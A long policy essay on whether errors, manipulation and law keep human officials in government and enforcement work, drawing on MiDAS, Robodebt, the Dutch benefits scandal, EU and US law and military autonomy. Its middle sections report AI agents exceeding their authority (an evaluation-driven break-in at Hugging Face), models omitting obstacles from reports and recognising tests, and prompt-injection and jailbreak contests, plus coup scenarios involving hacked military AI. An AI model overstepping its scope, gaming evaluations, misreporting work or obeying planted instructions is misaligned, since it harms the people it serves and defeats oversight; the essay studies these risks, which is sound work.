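Governments have sometimes used software before it was reliable. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The local news site Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to work without human oversight. The trade magazine Government Technology reports that it ran that way from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

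MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 residents. Some of them faced criminal charges, and the agency fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. If the 93% and 20,000 figures come from the same review, it covered about 21,500 cases, fewer than half of those flagged.

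The state auditor had already found that appeals upheld the accusation of fraud in only 8% of cases, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone could exaggerate the error rate, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the later review also covered cases that weren't appealed and gave almost the same result.

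The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 5% of the reversed fraud findings, the claimant had never been overpaid. A fraud finding requires an overpayment, so a simple automatic check could have caught these cases.

In April 2014, an administrative law judge wrote that one finding of fraud "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", but the system went on deciding cases without staff for another 15 months. In 2014 the agency also failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a graph in which the backlog of appeals peaks in April 2015, with more than 26,000 cases waiting for a judge. Removing staff from the original decisions had shifted much of the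 work to the people who heard the appeals.

In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. By May 2017, it had paid $722,093 in refunds. It owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases, and in many of the others it had never collected the penalty. Michigan agreed to broad reforms that year, but replacing the software took much longer. In 2023, ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases, the agency's director acknowledged the 93% error rate and described work on a $78 million replacement (Dale 2023, *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG*).

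MiDAS predates today's language models, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. The case is better evidence of how governments respond to errors. For 22 months, a state agency ran a system that was almost always wrong. The errors did not stop the agency from removing human review, though they later led it to bring people back. Errors therefore delay the replacement of staff only if someone with the power to stop it finds out about them and cares.

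Human offices also make many mistakes. Findings in Michigan that involved some staff had a lower error rate than the fully automated ones, but Government Technology still describes it as significant. During the pandemic, the same agency made $8.5 billion in improper payments, which Bridge Michigan attributes to sloppy hiring. Pahlka says that one in six SNAP eligibility decisions is wrong. At that rate, an office would make about 167,000 errors in a million claims, about eight times as many as software with a 2% error rate. The software would make fewer errors, but an agency choosing between them would also need to know which mistakes each made, because a false accusation of fraud does more harm than a benefit set slightly too high.

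### When a system exceeds its authority

MiDAS made errors of competence, meaning that it did its assigned task incorrectly. In an error of obedience, a system does something its operator has not authorised, though it may be entirely capable of the task.

Several cases of AI agents exceeding their authority came to light in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI agents also exceeded their authority in a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in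 internal tests.

The attack on Hugging Face took considerable skill, so greater competence would not have prevented it. A more capable agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage. Training may still make models more obedient. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

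A system that records no failures in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. If it performed a million tasks a year, even one failure in a thousand would mean 1,000 unauthorised acts. GPT-6 Astra scored zero, but OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of this problem.

By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so the delay to its customers was short. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding, from its safety report, that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is a serious flaw in unattended use, because a supervisor who no longer does the work relies on such reports to find mistakes. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested. If it can, its good behaviour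 in tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a ministry.

Obedience also requires understanding the instruction. A minister who gives a human official a vague order can usually count on her to guess what he would not want done in his name. Zvi argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's judgment soon after the release, though he says most of the feedback was negative too.

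### Which errors would a ruler accept?

A ruler might not mind a system that makes mistakes about benefits, because the harm falls on claimants. Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, did lasting harm before either government stopped. *The Chancellor Trap* suggests that capable states may also be better at hiding such failures. It finds that, from 2016 to 2024, countries with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These states may just make fewer mistakes, and the paper presents its analysis only as a test of plausibility. But if they are hiding failures, public pressure like that which ended unattended decisions in Michigan would come later or not at all.

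Some errors of competence threaten rulers. A tax system that misses large debts costs the treasury money, and a surveillance system that overlooks a conspiracy could lead to the ruler losing office. But a ruler can often limit the damage by keeping a few trusted people to review the largest debts or the most dangerous suspects.

Errors in which an AI system disobeys its orders are harder to contain, especially when the system is a guard or soldier. A benefits agent that exceeds its authority may expose private records, but an armed one could fire on the wrong crowd or on the ruler's own troops. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public therefore has a reason to keep people in the posts that matter most for a coup. This reason is stronger than the one that makes car companies cautious, because it applies even if nobody can hold him responsible.

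A ruler deciding whether to replace his guards with machines would have to consider that human guards can also disobey. Soldiers who want to mutiny have to find each other and risk betrayal, which protects the ruler unless discontent is widespread. Copies of one AI model could all depart from their orders at once because of a shared flaw, without needing to organise. A ruler with loyal troops therefore has good reason to wait for better machines, but one who already expects his soldiers to turn on him has less to lose by replacing them early.

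## Does the risk of manipulation by opponents keep humans in enforcement jobs?

An agency can estimate how often its benefits system gets cases wrong by chance. Police officers, prison guards and soldiers also deal with people who want them to make mistakes. If a smuggler learns that the software at a border post misreads one kind of van in a thousand, he will send that kind of van every time. In enforcement work, the average error rate matters less than whether an opponent can find the failures and trigger them when he chooses. Sceptics argue that such manipulation will keep humans in enforcement jobs even after AI has become reliable enough for a tax office.

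### How opponents manipulate AI systems

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and documents, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to give it instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why it is hard to stop. A well-built database keeps instructions separate from data, so it never treats a user's input as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Engineers can train it to favour its operator's instructions, but nothing inside the model enforces the separation. A suspect could therefore try to plant instructions in messages that an AI agent working for the police will search.

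Cameras have a similar weakness. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread road signs with small changes to the signs that a human driver would ignore. Opponents can also attack the signals a machine depends on. Jamming blocks a radio link with noise, so that a pilot loses contact with his drone. Spoofing imitates a real signal, such as one from a navigation satellite, to feed the machine false information. An intruder who breaks into the control network can give the machine orders directly.

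### What happened when thousands of people tried

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sponsored it along with several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly at every kind of task.

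Planting hostile text in material the agent would read worked much better than arguing with it directly, succeeding in 27.1% of sessions compared with 5.7%. For getting an agent to take a forbidden action, the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A robot guard might therefore do fairly well against a prisoner who pleads with it but badly against one who tampers with the records it consults.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest that set attackers a harder task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also left no sign of it in its report to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

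Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what a single try would achieve. But an opponent of the state can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 140 attempts and 90% after 460.

The failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, however. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and each scenario received the same number of attempts, they would have beaten it in about 30. The model seems to have been much weaker at some tasks than at others. A state that found the weak tasks before its opponents did could keep people on those and automate the rest.

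By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in such contests succeeded against some of the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, found that stronger automated attackers still got through, and did so more often as they became more capable. The Gemini models tested ran without the protections that Google can place around a model, so a deployed system might do better. Even so, a good score against this year's attackers is weak evidence of how a model will do against next year's. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools of this kind to use against AI agents.

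Models usually make fewer errors of competence as they improve, but their resistance to attack does not improve as reliably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that differences in models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from the first contest. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that developers put into them. In one heavily defended area, requests for help with biological weapons, experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. A state can therefore shorten the delay by paying for this work, but may not shorten it by waiting for more capable models.

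Both contests tested only agents that work on computers, so they are better evidence about the software that would read intelligence reports, keep watch lists and send out patrols than about the machines that would confront people in the street.

### Can anyone fix it?

David C writes that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", and advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells agents. Six months later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported the same view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance.

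OpenAI built an automated attacker to search its agent for weaknesses. In one attack it found, a test user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent obeyed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then retrained the agent against this class of attack. It compares prompt injection to scams against people, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that users can learn to spot a scam, but only the developer can repair an agent.

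The objection doesn't account for how much easier machines are to correct. OpenAI's correction reached every user in one update, while a police force has to train each recruit separately. Corruption among prison officers is also "never fully solved", yet governments continue to employ them. A government would want to know whether machines are easier to manipulate than the people they would replace.

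### Guards who can be bribed and guards who can be hacked

Suppose a prisoner has to get past three guards, each with a one in a hundred chance of falling for his trick. If the guards are people who judge independently, his chance of fooling all three is one in a million. If they are copies of one AI model with the same flaw, a trick that works on the first will probably work on the others, so his chance stays close to one in a hundred. He may also be able to rehearse, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a gang with a copy of the guard could practise on it for months without the prison noticing.

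Buying from different suppliers would only partly solve this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of "a risk of correlated failures", because attacks developed against one model often worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 in the later contest and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's models worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. A mixed force would thus be reasonably safe from an opponent who could beat only its weaker machines, but an opponent who could beat the strongest would have a good chance against the rest.

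Human guards do not judge independently either. They share training, pay and grievances, and they watch what their colleagues do. On 9 November 1989, the East German officers at Berlin's Bornholmer Strasse crossing let a growing crowd through without orders to do so. For the regime, this was a security failure at a critical post, and the crowd needed no technical skill to cause it.

A machine would not have been tired or worried about a crush, and it can't be bribed and has no family for a gang to threaten. But people still administer it, so a bribe that once went to a night guard could go to whoever holds the passwords. There would be fewer people to corrupt, and the state could watch them more closely, but each would be worth far more to a briber because a single administrator could open every door at once.

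Whether a guard's sympathy or refusal counts as a weakness depends on who is judging. For a ruler, an order fails whether an opponent tricked the guard or the guard decided that the order was wrong. In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Machines that could be hacked but could not refuse orders would remove that check and introduce a different weakness. Any crowd can appeal to a soldier's conscience, but only skilled attackers, such as criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services, are likely to exploit a flaw in the machine that replaced him. A ruler who feared his own citizens more than foreign spies might therefore prefer the machines.

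### Enforcers or only supervisors?

The risk of manipulation gives even such a ruler a reason to keep some people, but not necessarily as many as before. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises advice to companies from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend sending every high-impact action to a human, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. OpenAI likewise has its browser agent ask the user before it sends an email or buys something.

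If a prison with 200 guards followed this advice, machines might patrol, count inmates and deliver meals, while ten people approved any use of force. Those ten could still refuse to approve an unlawful beating, but they would be easy to replace, like the few caseworkers left in a largely automated benefits office.

Ten might be too few, because the approvers depend on what the system tells them. The second contest required attackers to hide their actions from the user, and they succeeded thousands of times. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a record of the agent's actions usually exists but is too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A supervisor who wanted to know whether a prisoner had really attacked a robot would have to use his own camera or walk to the cell. The more the prison relied on such independent checks, the more guards it would have to keep.

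David C favours a design rule, from an online discussion among developers, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose material it is processing. In the prison, an agent reading inmates' letters would then have no power to unlock doors. Another part of the system would have to do that, but it need not be a person. David C recommends ordinary software with fixed rules as a safeguard, and an inmate's arguments have no effect on a lock that opens only at set hours. People are hardest to remove where someone has to interpret a hostile person's behaviour and then take serious action, such as deciding whether an inmate who has collapsed is ill or is trying to get the door opened.

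Governments can ignore all of this advice. According to McKinsey figures cited by Help Net Security, 80% of organisations had adopted AI but only 10% had put governance for it in place. As with the errors in Michigan's fraud system, the risk of manipulation will keep people in their jobs only where someone with authority insists on it, or bring them back only after a sufficiently damaging attack.

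### Jamming pushes the other way

Manipulation by opponents can be a reason to remove the human from the loop, because a human supervisor needs a connection to the machine and an opponent can attack that connection. In Russia's war against Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drone makers have replaced the radio with a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control. Others have added software that steers the drone through the last stretch after the link fails, taking over a decision that the pilot would otherwise have made.

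So far, drone software assists soldiers more than it replaces them. A pilot has usually chosen the target before the software takes over, and soldiers still launch and supply the drone. A drone that steers itself by camera is harder to jam, but nobody is watching who could notice that the tank below is a decoy. How far armies automate will depend partly on whether their opponents make jamming or decoys the bigger problem. Wartime purchasing can also respond to a new jammer much faster than a peacetime ministry would.

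Police face less pressure than armies to adopt machines that can work without a radio link. Demonstrators seldom have military jammers, and a government controls most of the networks in its own territory, so it can usually keep supervisors connected to their machines. The stronger push towards autonomy in armies should worry anyone who expects friction to protect the institutions that matter most in a coup, because a ruler could later use the army's autonomous equipment against his own capital.

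### When the opponent is inside the palace

Most of the argument so far has assumed that the attacker is a criminal or a foreign enemy, and that human enforcers would make the state safer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider an attacker who is staging a coup. A plotter with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into many military systems at once, disable some and use the others to seize power. In one of their scenarios, a president does this to his own country's forces after the legislature opposes him.

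Forethought argues that a few software flaws could let hackers take over most of an arsenal, even though armies use many different systems. One AI company might get so far ahead that its systems would design most of the others, and in a rush they would reuse the same software. Forethought concedes that today's military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking alone to deliver a coup. The danger grows as armies replace soldiers with AI, so friction that delays the replacement also delays the danger.

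Keeping human soldiers doesn't remove the danger of a shared flaw if they all take advice from the same AI. In another Forethought scenario, officers in an army with human troops rely on a single AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells every officer at the same moment that the coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, so this message can help the plotters without their having to replace any soldiers.

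A plotter may also be the machine's authorised user. By December 2025, for every system it had tested, AISI had found at least one method that users could use to get round the model's rules across many kinds of forbidden request. It also found that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from models that anyone can download. These tests concerned dangerous information rather than orders to soldiers, but they bear on the proposal to train government AI to refuse illegal commands. A head of state with a few capable engineers and unrestricted access might need only days to undo such training. Fear, pay or the removal of objectors can also wear down human soldiers, but he would have to do this to many of them, and some would tell others what he was doing.

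Forethought recommends that armies develop their systems with AI from several independent companies, partly to guard against flaws planted by a developer, and that no single person control enough machines for a coup. Both measures would make a plotter's task harder, though the contest results suggest that separate suppliers can still share weaknesses. A ruler who fears that a rival might hack his forces could also keep a human unit near the palace that doesn't take its orders or information from the same network, but a ruler planning a coup would want to get rid of that unit first.

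## Does the law require a human official to decide and answer?

The risks of error and manipulation give a government reasons to keep people in their posts, but it can choose to accept those risks. A law that requires a human official is supposed to bind the government regardless of its preferences, as long as the law is in force.

Such laws may require an official to make the decision, review it when somebody objects, give reasons for it or merely sign it, and these duties protect very different numbers of jobs. An agency that makes a million benefit decisions a year would need about 300 people if an official had to spend half an hour on each one. If officials had to review only the 3% of cases in which the claimant objects, also at half an hour each, about nine people could do it. Nine people could also sign all million decisions if each signed 500 a day. A duty to give reasons might protect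 no jobs, because software can write the reasons.

### American limits on automated decisions

Federal purchasing rules forbid agencies from using contractors for "inherently governmental" functions, which a 1998 statute defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The rules' examples include commanding troops and conducting criminal investigations. The drafters had companies with human staff in mind. A vendor that ran a whole tax office with its own AI might well break the rules, but an agency that ran the same software itself, with one employee in charge, could argue that it was still performing the function.

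The constitutional guarantee of due process protects citizens, not officials' jobs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, who should give reasons, before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are stopped and told courts to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Under this test, the case for a human check weakens as software improves, because the check prevents fewer errors at the same cost. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein similarly suggests in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that automated enforcement might satisfy due process if AI proves more accurate than people.

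Due process eventually helped the victims of MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud-detection system. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that they could sue the state for damages, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. This came seven years after the agency stopped letting the system decide alone.

The American rules that most plainly require a person to decide are departmental policies. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. DHS revised the directive in September 2026, and its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, observes in *The Inevitable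 Presidential AI Model* that most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which a president has no legal duty to obey. DiNapoli was writing about a president's own use of AI, but a president can also tell agencies to rewrite the directives that bind them.

### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a general right. It entitles people not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions where the person has consented or a contract makes the automation necessary, but the person can then still ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome. The most important exception for a state is that national or EU law may authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable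 safeguards. A separate directive on police data has a similar rule and exception, and neither instrument covers national security.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to get round the word "solely" in Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose officials nearly always follow a fraud score could breach Article 22 even though a person signs every letter. A claimant would still have to show how heavily the officials relied on the score, which the officials may not know themselves.

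Germany has a more specific rule for its own administration. Since 2017, federal authorities have been able to fully automate an administrative act, such as a permit or a refusal, only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Officials therefore still handle the cases in which their judgment could change the outcome. But the parallel rules for tax and social security permit full automation unless something about the individual case calls for a person, so two of the state's largest clerical functions are legally among the easiest to automate.

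The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which is weaker than requiring a human decision. These systems include many used in policing, migration and public benefits. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must have the training and authority to do so. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for the police and border authorities. The Act does not apply to military and national-security systems. The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

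Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without special authorisation, as long as they tell people, let them make their case and provide human intervention on request. The stricter rule survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Most claimants have therefore lost the right to a human decision but can still get a human review. In the imaginary agency above, that change would cut 300 jobs to nine. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

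### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much depends on who enforces such rules. Welfare recipients there report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office's figures cover much longer periods. From 2016, the welfare agency's software spread those figures evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the second half. She would correctly report no earnings for those last 13 fortnights, but the average would show A$1,000 in each, so she would appear to have cheated. Before Robodebt, staff treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the payslips, and if she could not, the agency calculated a debt from the average.

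In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Australian social security law has long allowed a computer program to make decisions and treats them as those of the department's head, so on paper a senior official had decided every case. The scheme was unlawful because it relied on average income, which does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need new legislation.

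People inside the system also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the department's head in 2017 explaining what was wrong. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the debts several times that year. The department accepted his rulings in the individual cases and did not appeal, so no court settled the question for everyone else. The government did not renew Carney's appointment. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when a recipient named Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court.

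In 2023 the Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that Scott Morrison, who had promoted the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2024 the public service regulator concluded that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but most of its penalties did not apply to those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more. It also promised a legal framework for automated decisions. The officials and ministers responsible faced few personal consequences.

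### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did decide childcare allowance cases. The tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. If a parent could not document a small part of her own contribution, the authority read the law as requiring her to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score. An official manually reviewed high-scoring cases, but Amnesty reported that the official received no information about why the model had picked them.

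The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost homes, jobs or marriages because of debts they did not owe. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the families, but her superiors set the advice aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

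*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned the next month, but Mark Rutte won the following election and remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality, which meant one part of the state paid another. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each, the court abandoned its earlier interpretation of the law, and parliament softened the law.

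A rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented any of this, because officials had already handled the parents' files. Officials who believed the law left them no choice applied it as mechanically as a program would have. Germany's test allows automation where officials have no discretion, so it would apparently have let a machine do this part of the work. A legislature that writes a rigid rule may therefore also remove the legal reason for having an official apply it.

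### When the human only signs

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Green thinks the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty software and shift the blame onto the official at the end of the process. He proposes that agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the system.

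Later research supports part of this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, though, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. This effect did not appear among civil servants tested shortly after the benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them wary. Officials therefore won't necessarily approve whatever an algorithm recommends, but their vigilance may depend on recent bad publicity.

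*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to make results worse where the AI was better. As AI improves, a government will find it easier to argue that its legally required human costs money and adds mistakes. But these experiments measured accuracy, not whether the person would refuse to cut off an entire town's benefits. An official may be worth keeping for that purpose even if they add nothing to accuracy.

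An official who has 58 seconds for each case (500 in an eight-hour day) will rarely notice that something is wrong. Staff cuts make this worse and create pressure to drop the official altogether. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called always keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. KBIA's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* (2026) reports that the department lost nearly 27% of its workforce between September 2024 and December 2025.

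Rojas was describing IT agents with "minimal privileges" on closely monitored networks, and he did not propose that AI decide farm loans or food benefits. An official from Customs and Border Protection defended human oversight at the same event. Still, Rojas's argument would apply to any office that has lost enough staff. A rule that requires a human official can fail without anyone repealing it if the government does not fund the position.

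### Autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires the Pentagon to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting, and a commander might exercise that judgment once, when releasing a swarm of drones over an area. On the day of the revision, the official responsible told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also exempts cyber operations and unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover an autonomous surveillance drone or an AI that disables a rival's network.

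On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The order set a 90-day deadline and aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to object to any revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. Meanwhile, it has sped up related reviews. A memo of 28 September calls for legal review of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later, the defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

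The Pentagon's six principles for "responsible AI" have even less force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The GAO official who led the review called the principles "a memo, right, at the end of the day". The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts.

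In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's central phrase into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill were enacted, a president could no longer drop the directive's requirement by memorandum. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, so the Pentagon would still decide how much of it is appropriate.

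### The official who can go to prison

A human official can refuse an order partly because the law holds him personally responsible for what he does. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear (O'Keefe et al., *Law-Following AI*, 2025). According to O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, 2026), officials resist because the law protects them from dismissal if they refuse to break it, because a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they comply, and because they have their own moral and political commitments. They can also leak, as people did about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The three scholars expect AI systems to lack these motives by default, because their makers will build them to obey and keep secrets.

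In one scenario in *Law-Following AI*, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and they hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity might protect the president from prosecution, although lawyers dispute how far it reaches. Human commandos given the same order would still face prison, and a single refusal or leak could have stopped the plan. With AI agents, the only people left to punish might be those who built or deployed the system, and they may not have known about the order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that broad immunity doctrines already protect the government and its agents from many lawsuits.

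Rozenshtein's lecture goes further and argues that such a government would fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. He starts from Supreme Court rulings that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must oversee the execution of the laws because the whole nation elects him. No president has been able to do this, since he cannot know what nearly three million employees are doing, and they can stall or misread his orders. A model trained on his speeches and orders could remove this limit. Agencies could check every memo against it, and it could supply a presidential view on questions he has never considered, such as the labelling of organic food. On this reading, software that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions would put the Court's theory into practice.

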